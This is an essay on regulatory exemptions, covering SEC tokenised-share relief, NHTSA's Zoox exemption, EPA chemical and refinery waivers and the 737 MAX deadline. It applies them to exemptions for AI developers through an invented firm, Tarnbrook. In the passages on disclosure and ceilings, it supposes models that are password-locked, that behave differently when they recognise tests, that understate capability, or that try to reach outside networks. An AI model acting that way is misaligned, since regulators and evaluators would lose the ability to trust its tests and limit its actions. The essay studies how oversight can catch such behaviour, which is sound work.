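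One episode suggests that resale limits matter. In 1992 the SEC relaxed Rule 504, a Regulation D exemption for small offers, so that companies could raise up to $1 million from almost anyone and buyers could resell immediately. Fraudsters used it to obtain cheap shares, talk up the price and sell to the public. The SEC tightened the rule again in 1999. The episode doesn't show how common such fraud was, but it explains why most private placements come with a holding period, which keeps a sale to a few qualified buyers from becoming a public offer the next day.

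### The innovation exemption

The SEC's newest exemption is partly an experiment. It covers trading in *tokenised* shares, which are shares of listed companies represented as tokens on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). The SEC adopted it on 17 September 2026, two days after the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate digital assets, failed in the Senate. The Block's *It's here* (2026) reports that the exemption took effect immediately.

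WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) explains that trading venues that meet the order's conditions don't count as exchanges, and some firms that supply these venues with shares don't count as dealers. The venues use automated market makers, programs that set prices from the ratio of assets in a pool instead of matching buyers with sellers. Mondaq's *The SEC's New "Innovation Exemption"* says these programs conflict with the ordinary trading rules because they don't check whether another exchange has a better price.

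In return, the venues must operate largely in the open. The main duties, according to Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking*, are to publish a detailed notice at least 30 days before launch, use public and auditable software, release transaction data free of charge within 10 minutes, keep extensive records and consent to SEC examination. A venue must also disclose its affiliates' trading on the venue, according to the SEC announcement in Newsfile's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption to Facilitate the Trading of Tokenized NMS Stock* (2026). This last duty addresses a conflict of interest, since a venue's owner could otherwise trade against its customers without their knowledge.

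The SEC also limited the size of the experiment. A venue in the lower tier may trade up to 75 stocks and 0.25 per cent of average daily share volume, and one in the upper tier may trade up to 250 stocks and 2.5 per cent. A venue that repeatedly exceeds the volume limit in a stock must stop trading that stock for three months.

Much of the law still applies. A token must give its holder the same dividends, votes and other rights as the ordinary share. Companies can't use the venues to issue new shares, and every sale still needs registration or an exemption under the 1933 Act, as National Law Review's *SEC Issues ‘Innovation Exemption’ for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* points out.

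The most disputed condition applies when someone unconnected to a company tokenises its shares. The venue must give the company written notice and wait at least 30 days, and it can't start trading if the company objects in time. If the company doesn't respond, trading can begin. SIFMA's *SEC Innovation Exemption for Tokenized NMS Stocks and Distributed Ledger Trading Venues* (2026), a letter from the trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, recommends requiring the company's active consent, allowing more time to object, and letting a company opt out of all venues at once. SIFMA also complains that nobody could comment on the order before it took effect. Some of its members may lose business to the new venues, but many are also public companies, or belong to one, and could receive these notices themselves.

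By late October, more than 20 companies had used the right to object against a tokenisation venture between OKX, a crypto exchange, and ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, according to Graham (2026) in *The SEC’s innovation exemption is facing its first test*.

The exemption is in force until 17 September 2031. The Legal 500's *The SEC's Innovation Exemption* (2026) quotes the SEC describing it as an "interim, targeted measure" that should produce data for later rules. In December Atkins said staff should begin formal rulemaking in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). Traders Union's *SEC tokenization exemption may offer interim relief, but not full regulatory certainty* reports that former SEC lawyers warned before the order came out that such an exemption would be less durable than a rule, yet hard to unwind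 once firms relied on it.

A similar exemption for firms testing AI is only an idea. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Atkins responded to a question about a bill to create AI testing programmes at financial regulators. He hadn't read the bill but liked its premise, and said he had been considering an innovation exemption for entrepreneurs in a "sandbox-like environment", according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* (2026). He wanted it to be limited in time and scope, transparent, flexible and focused on investor protection. The order that followed in September covers tokenised shares, and the SEC does not appear to have adopted anything comparable for AI. Any such exemption would concern AI in financial services, because the SEC has no general authority over how developers train frontier models.

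### People who never agreed to the risk

Securities disclosure protects buyers because they can act on it. An investor who dislikes what she reads can decline to buy or offer a lower price, and the underpricing after 2012 suggests that investors do the latter. A company that discloses little gets less for its shares, so even an exemption with weak disclosure leaves the buyer some protection.

Securities disclosure lets investors decide whether to take a risk, but AI can harm people who never had that choice. Tarnbrook, an invented developer, already sells a model that sometimes writes malware. If a criminal uses that malware against a hospital, the patients haven't bought anything from Tarnbrook. An honest description of the model's flaw on Tarnbrook's website wouldn't have helped them, and might have helped the criminal. Tarnbrook also doesn't have to offer the patients a lower price for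 taking the risk, as a company selling shares would for its investors, so it has less reason to reduce the risk on its own.

A buyer also can't consent on anyone else's behalf. If a bank tests an experimental AI model on its own accounts and only its own money is at risk, a rule like Rule 506 would make sense, because the bank can hire experts, ask questions and refuse. But if the model decides who gets a mortgage, the applicants carry part of the risk. When a model could help with cyberattacks, vetting matters for a different reason. The regulator needs to know whether a customer will misuse the model or let it leak, and the customer's wealth is almost no guide to that.

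The distinction between buyers and outsiders is less sharp than it seems. After a corporate fraud, employees can lose their jobs and suppliers can go unpaid, even though none of them bought shares. Public disclosure also helps people who aren't customers, such as journalists, researchers and legislators, put pressure on a company. An AI developer with a reputation to protect may change its plans because of what it has to publish. But this pressure is unreliable, and it works badly when the danger is technical or the company expects to keep its customers anyway.

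Ordinary company reports don't solve the problem either. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee considered a proposal to make companies define AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. Chairman Atkins rebuffed the proposal, saying that existing rules already require companies to report AI matters that are material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Information is *material* in securities law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This test is sensible for investors, but it can miss serious dangers to others. If a large developer's model could cause $2 billion of damage to strangers and the developer would probably pay $10 million of it, its shareholders may have little reason to care. Many AI companies are also private and don't file public reports.

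Limits based on company size also transfer badly from securities law to AI safety rules. Securities law can reasonably excuse small companies from some financial reporting because their investors can lose only what they put in. But a small developer's model can do damage far beyond the money invested in it, especially once the public can download it.

The dispute over tokenised shares offers a better precedent, because the company whose shares are tokenised is also not a party to the trade. The SEC required that the company get notice, a waiting period and a right to refuse, rather than assuming that disclosure to buyers would protect it. But a venue can find the company's address in its public filings, while Tarnbrook can't write to everyone its model might harm. And if millions of people each held a veto, they would block every exemption. In practice, a regulator, probably with help from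 independent evaluators, has to read the disclosure for them and be able to refuse the exemption.

### What an exempted developer would disclose

Each reader of the disclosure should therefore get the information that it can use. The regulator has to decide whether to grant, change or end the exemption. An evaluator has to check whether what the company told the regulator is true. The public needs enough to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. For Tarnbrook's 30-day project, the condition could look like this:

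| Information | Regulator | Independent evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, dates, model and rule lifted | In full, before the start | In full, before the start | In full, before the start |
| Safeguards | Full design | Full design, with a right to inspect | Summary that doesn't help an attacker |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | All results, including bad ones | All results, raw data and access to the model | Main findings, after review |
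| Logs of what the model did | Regular summaries, and any log on request | Complete logs | Total use and main activities |
| Incidents and broken conditions | Within a short deadline | At the same time | Promptly, with dangerous details removed |
| Results of the project | Full report | Full report, with a right to add comments | Summary, including any gain in capability |

The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. Issuers file Form D with the SEC only after the first sale, which is tolerable when the buyers chose the risk. Regulation A is the better model for AI because SEC staff review the offering circular before anybody can buy. Tarnbrook should file its safeguards and test results before it switches the new model on. It would have to amend the filing before connecting the machines to a network or extending the work to other projects.

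The regulator should also see the unfavourable results. A developer that runs 20 evaluations and submits only the best five misleads the regulator about the model, even if each result is accurate. Tarnbrook would have to list every relevant test it ran, with the model version tested, and explain any test it abandoned. A fixed form would make developers' results easier to compare. The SEC's advisory committee found that investors have trouble comparing companies' AI risks, and a regulator would have the same trouble if every developer chose its own measures.

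An evaluator needs direct access because it can't detect a password-locked model or a missing log from documents alone. It could repeat a sample of Tarnbrook's tests and compare the logs with the computing power the company used. If the logs covered 400 hours of work and the machines had run for 900, Tarnbrook would have to explain the difference. The public should know who the evaluator is and who pays it, for the same reason that a tokenised-share venue must disclose its affiliates' trades.

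Some people outside the government need more than the public summary because they can prevent harm. Tarnbrook's business customers and the companies that run security software could block the style of request that produces malware if they knew what it was. The patients in the hospital still can't protect themselves, but the hospital's suppliers can partly protect them. Tarnbrook could give these companies the details in confidence while it works on the repair, and publish them once the repair is in place. Software firms already handle many security flaws this way.

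Tarnbrook would have good reasons to keep certain things secret. The model's weights, the layout of Tarnbrook's security systems and the exact requests that produce malware could all help an attacker. Its training methods are valuable to rivals, and the logs may contain personal data. The regulator doesn't need copies of everything, and a government database of model weights would attract thieves. The evaluator can inspect the most sensitive material on Tarnbrook's premises.

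Commercial embarrassment is a much weaker reason for withholding information. Tarnbrook shouldn't be able to hide that it has an exemption, that a safeguard failed, or that the model turned out to be more capable than the application claimed. When it withholds something from the public, it should state what kind of information is missing and why, and the evaluator should confirm that the reason is genuine. Each claim of secrecy should have an end date, since a flaw that is dangerous to describe now may be harmless to describe a few months later. These requirements go further than the AI Futures Project's proposal to let auditors approve particular omissions, because the public would at least know that something is missing.

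Developers may object that even confidential disclosure is risky, because officials leak and some later take jobs at rival companies. But the biotechnology firms' response to the 2012 reforms suggests that companies can be quite willing to show a regulator their valuable secrets if it keeps them from competitors, at least for a while. A developer may accept a very detailed private filing more readily than a moderately detailed public one. Private filing also creates a risk that the regulator becomes too comfortable with the companies it supervises and nobody outside can tell. Publishing every exemption granted, with its conditions and results, limits this risk but can't remove it.

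A disclosure condition also works only if someone has the time and skill to read the reports. If Tarnbrook reported on the third day that its model had tried to reach an outside network, but the regulator didn't open the report until the fortieth, the report would have been useless even though it was accurate and on time. For incidents of that kind, the exemption should require Tarnbrook to stop work without waiting to be told, and to resume only with permission.

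## Limits on how much may be sold, used or tested

Reports inform a regulator of an accident only after it has happened. Many exemptions therefore also carry a *capacity limit*, a cap on how much the holder may sell, use or test. The cap limits the damage while the regulator finds out whether the product is safe. In a crowdfunding offer, a cap on the money raised also caps investors' losses. A cap on the number of cars limits harm much less precisely, because a car can do damage worth far more than its price.

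### The ceiling on vehicle exemptions

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and may not sell one that fails to meet a federal safety standard. Many of these standards assume a human driver, who needs mirrors, pedals and windscreen wipers. A company that wants to sell a car without them must get an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under 49 U.S.C. § 30113, the exemption must be consistent with the public interest and rest on one of four grounds.

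| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Ceiling | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship despite a good-faith effort | None on exempt vehicles, but the company may have built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest production year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would help develop or field-test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
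| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help develop or field-test the vehicle without making it unreasonably less safe | 2,500 sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Overall safety | The standard keeps off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as those that comply | 2,500 sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |

The ceiling applies to each exemption separately, so ten companies with one exemption each could together sell 25,000 vehicles a year. It also limits the number of vehicles, not the miles they drive, so a robotaxi that works 16 hours a day counts the same as a private car that stands in a garage, even though the robotaxi meets many more pedestrians.

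Exemption holders have few standing duties to report. Every exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label listing the standards it doesn't meet. A company renewing an exemption with a 2,500-vehicle ceiling must also state how many vehicles it has sold, according to eCFR's *Part 555—Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*. Neither the statute nor this regulation requires exemption holders to report crashes, but NHTSA has a separate order on incidents involving automated vehicles, and the agency can add duties to the terms of each exemption.

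### Cars without a steering wheel

The main recent case is Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox certified that the vehicle met the federal standards. According to an NHTSA investigation record, the agency opened an audit of that claim in March 2023, inspected two vehicles, and reported several apparent breaches in December 2024. Zoox then asked for a demonstration exemption, which sets no limit on the number of vehicles but doesn't allow commercial service. NHTSA granted the exemption in August 2025, its first for American-built vehicles.

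Zoox needed an exemption under section 30113 to charge fares. NHTSA gave notice of the application in September 2025, and in March 2026 it invited comments on the application's merits and possible conditions. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption on the overall safety ground. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and wipers. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as only the second exemption of this type for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers.

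Few other companies have received such an exemption. General Motors' Cruise applied for one for its Origin shuttle but never received it, as Levin notes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. In July 2026 NHTSA was still reviewing Robomart's application for a low-speed driverless vehicle. Tesla had begun building its Cybercab, which also lacks manual controls, without explaining how it would get approval.

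Zoox may add up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, but its fleet in July was 105. The statutory ceiling is therefore unlikely to limit it for some time, and the other conditions matter more. According to the Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, the main ones require Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States, and publish maps of where the vehicles run. Zoox also can't sell the vehicles to the public.

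NHTSA can also change these conditions as it learns. The *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes "operational authorizations", which set where and how exempt vehicles may operate. The agency issues the first one together with the exemption. The company can later ask to add new areas or vehicle capabilities, and NHTSA publishes each new version. NHTSA can therefore widen what the vehicles may do in stages without reopening the exemption, but Congress fixed the limit on the number of vehicles.

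These conditions mostly concern the driving software, although the exemption covers equipment such as wipers and mirrors. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said he was confident that the vehicle's systems outperform the requirements they replace, but he still wanted to make sure that the software drives properly. The agency has no performance standard for driving software yet, so the exemption gave it leverage over that software that it would otherwise have lacked.

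The 2,500 ceiling doesn't apply to most of Zoox's competitors. Sidley points out that most robotaxis on American roads meet every federal standard and need no exemption. These standards don't limit how many ordinary cars a company can deploy with new driving software. The ceiling therefore restricts unusual cars, although the greater uncertainty is probably about driving software. A ceiling on AI models could miss the source of risk in the same way. If the default rule covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a ceiling attached to exemptions from it wouldn't limit a smaller model with the same dangerous ability.

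Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) objects that NHTSA plans to let its oversight evolve with Zoox's technology while writing national standards, which could then suit Zoox and keep rivals out. The worry is reasonable while Zoox is the only company with such an exemption. Publishing each authorisation helps because rivals can see what Zoox had to do and ask for the same terms, but it doesn't give them Zoox's two years of experience with paid operation.

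The ceiling may soon matter less. NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which Zoox is exempt, and it acknowledges in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. Vehicles that comply with the new standards would have no ceiling. NHTSA has also issued an interim rule that lets an exemption cover vehicles built before it was granted. This spares companies from scrapping usable cars, but it also lets a manufacturer build a large number of vehicles first and then argue that refusing the exemption would waste them.

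### Bills to raise the ceiling

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the ceiling to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. The Senate never passed it. A new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, would also raise the ceiling, but it was still pending in June 2026. By then, a related vehicle safety bill had moved forward without major provisions on automated vehicles.

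Proposals for automated trucks have had more success in Congress. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill with a federal framework for these trucks. The bill would require manufacturers to document that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* describes this committee vote, though its title refers to House passage. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the bill wouldn't reach the House floor until after the August recess. In August, Sidley still gave 2,500 as the legal maximum for exempt vehicles.

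The 2017 bill raised its ceiling each year, a weakness that AI legislators could easily repeat. A company that had sold 200 cars in the first year, and learned very little from them, would still have been eligible for a much larger exemption in the second.

### Ten tonnes of a new chemical

American chemical law allows a shorter review for new chemicals made in small amounts. A company that wants to make a new chemical must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance and wait for the agency to assess the risk. Under the regulation 40 CFR 723.50, a company that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA reviews in 30 days. The agency must still conclude that the chemical won't present an unreasonable risk. The company must keep to the uses and safeguards it described, and must go through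 the full review before it makes more than the exemption allows.

Exempting small quantities is sensible for most chemicals, because people can't be exposed to more of a substance than exists. When several companies want an exemption for the same chemical, the EPA can also consider the combined exposure. This keeps small exemptions from adding up to a large one, as they could if ten carmakers each sold 2,500 exempt cars.

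However, weight is a poor guide to risk when a small amount of a chemical lasts for decades. The EPA had approved hundreds of these exemptions for PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, before it changed the rule in December 2024 to exclude them. The same change stopped companies from starting production simply because the 30 days had passed without an objection. A ceiling on AI use would need similar exclusions, because ten thousand sessions with a model that can design pathogens are more dangerous than ten thousand with a translation tool.

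### How a clean record can raise the ceiling

Congress didn't derive 2,500 from a calculation of risk, but a regulator can derive a ceiling from a product's record. Suppose a developer has run a model for 10,000 independent sessions without an incident. As with Tarnbrook's tests, the highest incident rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n* after *n* clean sessions. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

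With 10,000 sessions without an incident, the upper bound is 3 incidents per 10,000. If the developer then opened the model to 10 million sessions, that rate would produce about 3,000 incidents. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 sessions are too few to show it.

The regulator can avoid this jump by deciding how many incidents it could tolerate in the next stage. Call that number *B*. After *n* clean sessions, a stage of *N* sessions could produce about 3*N*/*n* incidents, so the ceiling should be *N* = *nB*/3. If the regulator can tolerate 30 minor incidents, the next stage can be ten times as long as the whole record so far:

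| Clean sessions so far | Highest plausible incident rate | Ceiling for the next stage | Incidents at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 100,000 | 30 |
| 110,000 | 1 in 36,667 | 1,100,000 | 30 |
| 1,210,000 | 1 in 403,333 | 12,100,000 | 30 |

The developer passes 10 million sessions at the third stage, and no stage risks more than about 30 incidents. A stricter regulator that tolerated only 3 could let the developer at most double its record at each stage, and the ceiling wouldn't pass 10 million until the eleventh. Choosing *B* requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics. It depends on the kind of incident, since thirty pieces of working malware could close several hospitals, while thirty wrong train times would only be a nuisance.

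The process can continue after an incident. If one occurred during the first 110,000 sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the next ceiling would fall from 1.1 million to about 700,000. The regulator would also want to know the cause, because a fault that the developer has found and repaired is a weaker sign of future incidents than one nobody can explain.

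Limiting how much a product is used limits the evidence about its safety as well as the harm it can do. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robotaxi's rate is below one per 100 million miles, its operator would need about 300 million miles without a death. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 105 would take 57 years and a fleet of 2,500 about two years and five months. A limit can therefore be too low for operators to ever gather the evidence that would justify raising it. Regulators can partly get around this by counting more frequent, less serious events, such as minor crashes and bad stops, though a vehicle that has few of these may still have a rare and deadly flaw.

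### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula counts incidents but does not account for their severity. Suppose a model could help someone kill thousands of people in a single session, and the regulator wants the chance of this to stay below 1 per cent over 10 million sessions. The rate per session would have to be below one in a billion. To show that from a record with no incidents, the developer would first have to run 3 billion sessions, 300 times as many as it is asking for. Raising the ceiling in steps cannot solve this problem, so for harms of this kind the regulator needs other evidence before it allows even the smallest stage, such as proof that the model lacks the ability or that safeguards block it.

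The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but every copy of a model has the same flaws. When Zoox found that its cars might not detect heavy smoke, it had to recall all 105 to update the software. Chatbot users also copy each other. A model may run for a million sessions before someone finds a phrase that defeats its safeguards, then fail thousands of times in an afternoon once that person posts it online.

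A record also provides less evidence when its sessions are similar. Suppose the 10,000 clean sessions came from 50 business customers with 200 sessions each. If sessions from the same customer have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. The record then provides as much evidence as about 480 independent sessions, and the plausible rate rises from 3 per 10,000 to about 63. A regulator should therefore require a trial to include varied sessions as well as a large number of them.

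Tests are another source of error because a model may behave differently when it can recognise them. Counting real use instead of tests reduces this problem, but a model with a perfect record in a restricted setting can still misbehave once it gets more freedom. If Tarnbrook's new model completed all 10,000 repair tasks on isolated machines without an incident, that would be almost no evidence of how it behaves with a network connection. Each stage should therefore relax as few limits as possible. A developer that wants more users and a new tool should get them one at a time, and the count should restart if the model changes substantially.

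Finally, a clean record shows only that no one noticed an incident. If monitoring catches one incident in five, the bound is 15/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and 10,000 sessions with no recorded incidents are consistent with a true rate of 15 per 10,000. Under this formula, better monitoring raises a developer's ceiling, but only if the regulator measures the detection rate itself, for example by planting fake incidents in the logs. Otherwise, a developer could get a cleaner record by monitoring less carefully.

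### What a ceiling on AI could count

AI has no obvious unit that is as easy to count as cars or kilograms. Regulators could limit at least five things, but each limit would leave a different gap.

| Limit | What it bounds | How a developer or user could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people can misuse the model or depend on it | Share accounts, or sell access to one business that serves millions |
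| Sessions | How many chances the model has to fail | Pack thousands of actions into one long session |
| Computing power | How much work the model can do, or how large a training run can be | Use more efficient methods, rent machines abroad, or split the work between affiliates |
| Permitted tools | What the model can do directly, such as send email, run code or make payments | Have a person or another program carry out the model's instructions |
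| Capability level | How dangerous the model's help could be | Understate its ability in tests, or improve it afterwards with training or tools |

Limits on the number of users and sessions suit frequent, moderate harms, such as bad medical advice or leaked personal data. They are weak against catastrophic misuse, since one user may be enough to cause it. Limits on tools and capability restrict how much damage a single incident can do, so a regulator would usually want at least one limit of each kind. Counting actions instead of sessions would fix the most obvious problem with session limits for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, which is that a single session may contain a week's work.

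Computing power can be measured at the data centre without reading anyone's conversations. It is probably the best available measure for internal research, which has no customers to count. But as methods improve, each unit of computing power does more useful work, so a fixed ceiling gradually becomes looser. A regulator would have to lower it now and then to keep it equally strict.

Tarnbrook's exemption for repairing its older model could allow up to 10,000 tasks and a fixed number of machine hours, and ban network connections. The auditor could check all three conditions against the logs.

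All of these limits depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, add tools to it and run it with no one tracking or limiting its use. Before the weights are published, the regulator has to determine the worst harm the model could cause, because it can't start with a small exemption and expand it later.

### Whose confidence should move the boundary

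A stepwise ceiling also needs a rule about whose judgement counts. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its model, a developer and a regulator start with the same belief about whether a technology is beneficial or harmful, but only the developer can learn more over time. The regulator doesn't know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn or how fast. It looks for the policy that gives the best result under the least favourable learning process.

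The proposed scheme resembles a regulatory sandbox. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then faces no further charge for each additional step, up to a hard quota. Below the quota, the developer is free to respond to bad news because extra steps carry no charge. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence, so any discovery that makes it stop would have made the regulator stop too. At the quota, the developer must stop however confident it has become.

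Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax that rises with each step can fail very badly, with no upper limit on losses in their model, even though it seems more flexible than a quota. For example, a developer may be willing to continue if it is 60 per cent sure the technology is safe, while the regulator would want to be 90 per cent sure. Each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, so it stays just above 60 per cent and keeps going. A regulator with the same belief would have stopped long before. This failure is most likely where harm is rare and extreme, because people would then see a long quiet period whether or not the technology was safe.

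When the regulator learns as well, the quota can change, but only when the regulator's own belief changes. The developer's growing confidence is not a reason to raise it, even if the developer is better informed, because the regulator can't tell a developer whose optimism is justified from one that merely has more to gain. Sessions without incident can count if the regulator has checked them and they are informative about the harm in question. Ten thousand such sessions are good evidence about common faults but almost no evidence about a catastrophe that would occur once in a billion sessions.

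The result assumes that development is irreversible, that both sides are willing to go further as they become more optimistic, and that the regulator can observe how far the developer has gone and enforce the quota. The model also leaves out liability after the fact, which might make a developer more careful. Irreversibility fits scientific knowledge and published weights well, but it fits less well for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which the company can switch off. A regulator could reasonably be less strict there than a worst-case analysis implies. Requiring independent judgement seems right in both cases, since a company that can switch off its chatbot may still not want to.

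The 2017 vehicle bill would have failed this test because it tied the limit to dates rather than evidence. NHTSA's operational authorisations could pass or fail, depending on how the agency uses them. They would fail if it let Zoox into a new city because Zoox had become more confident in its software, since the boundary would then depend on the company's belief rather than the regulator's. They would pass if it did so because bad stops per 10,000 trips had fallen and its own staff had checked the figures against the vehicles' logs.

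## Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

A ceiling limits how much harm an exempted product can do, but an exemption also needs a way to end. The five common ways to end one differ in who has to act and in what happens if nobody does.

| What ends the exemption | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A set date | The holder, by asking for a renewal | The exemption lapses |
| An event, such as a new standard or the end of an emergency | Usually an official, by declaring that the event has happened | The exemption continues |
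| A ceiling | The holder, by counting and stopping in time | The holder exceeds the limit until the regulator notices |
| A broken condition | Usually the regulator, by finding the breach and responding to it | The exemption continues |
| New evidence of danger | The regulator, by collecting and judging the evidence | The exemption continues |

A *sunset clause* ends an exemption on a set date unless someone renews it. It is the only one of the five that protects the public when the regulator is busy or undecided, though an exemption can still outlast its end date. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is considering a timely request to renew it, and the Act counts statutory exemptions as licences. NHTSA's rules for vehicle exemptions work the same way. Zoox's exemption ends on 31 July 2028, but if the company applies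 for renewal at least 60 days earlier, it can keep operating until the agency decides. This is fair to a company that applied on time, but it also lets an agency's delay extend the exemption.

An event is a good expiry point for an exemption when anyone can see that it has happened, as with the publication of a standard. Whether an emergency has ended is more a matter of opinion. The US public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, but emergency authorisations for tests and medicines continued because they depended on separate declarations that the health secretary had not ended.

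A law can make an exemption lapse automatically when the holder breaks a condition. Automatic lapse suits serious, easily recognised breaches, such as connecting an isolated machine to the internet. It works badly for late paperwork, because a company could discover that it had been acting unlawfully for weeks over a missing form.

Withdrawal is hardest when it rests on new evidence of danger, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. US agencies must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they withdraw the licence, unless the holder acted wilfully or public safety requires speed. An AI exemption could avoid some of the argument by stating in advance what evidence would end it. Tarnbrook's exemption could end, for example, if an evaluator found that the new model had a dangerous ability that the application said it lacked.

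### Twenty years of relief for small refineries

Since 2005 Congress has required American refineries to blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into petrol and diesel, or to buy credits from companies that have done so. It exempted all small refineries, those that process no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, until 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds Small Refineries Remain Eligible for Renewable Fuel Standard Exemptions* (2021), the EPA then extended the exemption for 24 refineries for 2011 and 2012. After that, a small refinery could petition "at any time" for an extension on the ground of "disproportionate economic hardship", and the EPA had 90 days to decide. It granted 7 petitions for 2015 and 35 for 2017.

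Three of the refineries that received these later exemptions had gone without one for some time. Biofuel producers sued, and a federal appeals court agreed that an exemption cannot be extended once it has ended. The court thought this reading would steer small refineries towards compliance over time. The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three.

In *HollyFrontier Cheyenne Refining, LLC v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority read "extension" to mean additional time, which need not be unbroken. It gave the examples of a student who asks for an extension after missing a deadline and of Congress "extending" unemployment benefits that had lapsed months earlier. The majority also noted that Congress knows how to require "consecutive" or "successive" extensions and had not done so here. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the word's natural meaning was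 that something must exist before anyone can extend it.

The dissent's reading seems closer to ordinary English, but it would have given refineries a strange incentive not to comply. A refinery that complied for one year would have lost its right to relief forever, while one that never complied could have renewed its exemption indefinitely. Neither reading would have made the exemption end, which Congress could have done by setting a final date or a maximum number of renewals.

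The number of exemptions has since depended heavily on who runs the EPA. In 2022 the agency denied more than a hundred petitions, and in 2024 an appeals court set aside most of those denials. The agency adopted a more generous method in August 2025. On 31 August 2026 it decided 34 petitions for the 2025 compliance year, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). It granted 18 full exemptions and 11 half exemptions, denied three petitions and found two ineligible. Four weeks earlier it had ruled on six petitions for 2023 and 2024, granting one full exemption and two half exemptions, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA issues decisions on 6 SRE petitions, 36 SRE petitions remain pending*.

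The August exemptions covered 1.76 billion credits and benefited small refineries owned by large companies, including Marathon and Chevron, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*. Ethanol credits rose to $2.07 each that day. At that price, the exempted credits would have been worth about $3.6 billion, which explains why farmers' groups and oil companies lobbied so hard the week before.

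Each refinery has to prove hardship again for every year. The exemption probably lasted this long anyway because the test measures hardship, not progress toward compliance. A refinery that spends nothing on preparing to comply may find compliance just as expensive the following year. Secrecy probably also made weak claims harder to challenge. In 2021 the EPA still treated petitioners' names as confidential, so the biofuel producers had to identify the three refineries from press reports and company filings.

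The EPA can limit the damage by making other refineries blend more. Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* reports that the agency's fuel rule of March 2026 shifted 70 per cent of the volumes exempted for 2023 to 2025 onto the requirements for 2026 and 2027. The August exemptions far exceeded the 990 million credits the EPA had expected for 2025, so it now plans to shift another 770 million. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, objects that this rewards exempt refineries at the expense of the rest. An AI regulator couldn't use this remedy for most safety duties. A large refinery can blend a small one's share of ethanol, but extra testing of a rival's model wouldn't make Tarnbrook's safer.

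### Two deadlines for the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be for a legislature to keep to its own deadline. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless their cockpit alerts met the modern standard. The FAA had excused the MAX from part of that standard in 2014. Boeing expected to have two further versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, certified before the deadline, but was late with both.

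Boeing argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer if all the cockpits work alike, and its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the crash victims opposed any relief. Four days before the deadline, Congress lifted it for both aircraft in a spending bill, but attached conditions. The whole MAX fleet must get an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have these features from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must fit them to existing aircraft within three years of the certification.

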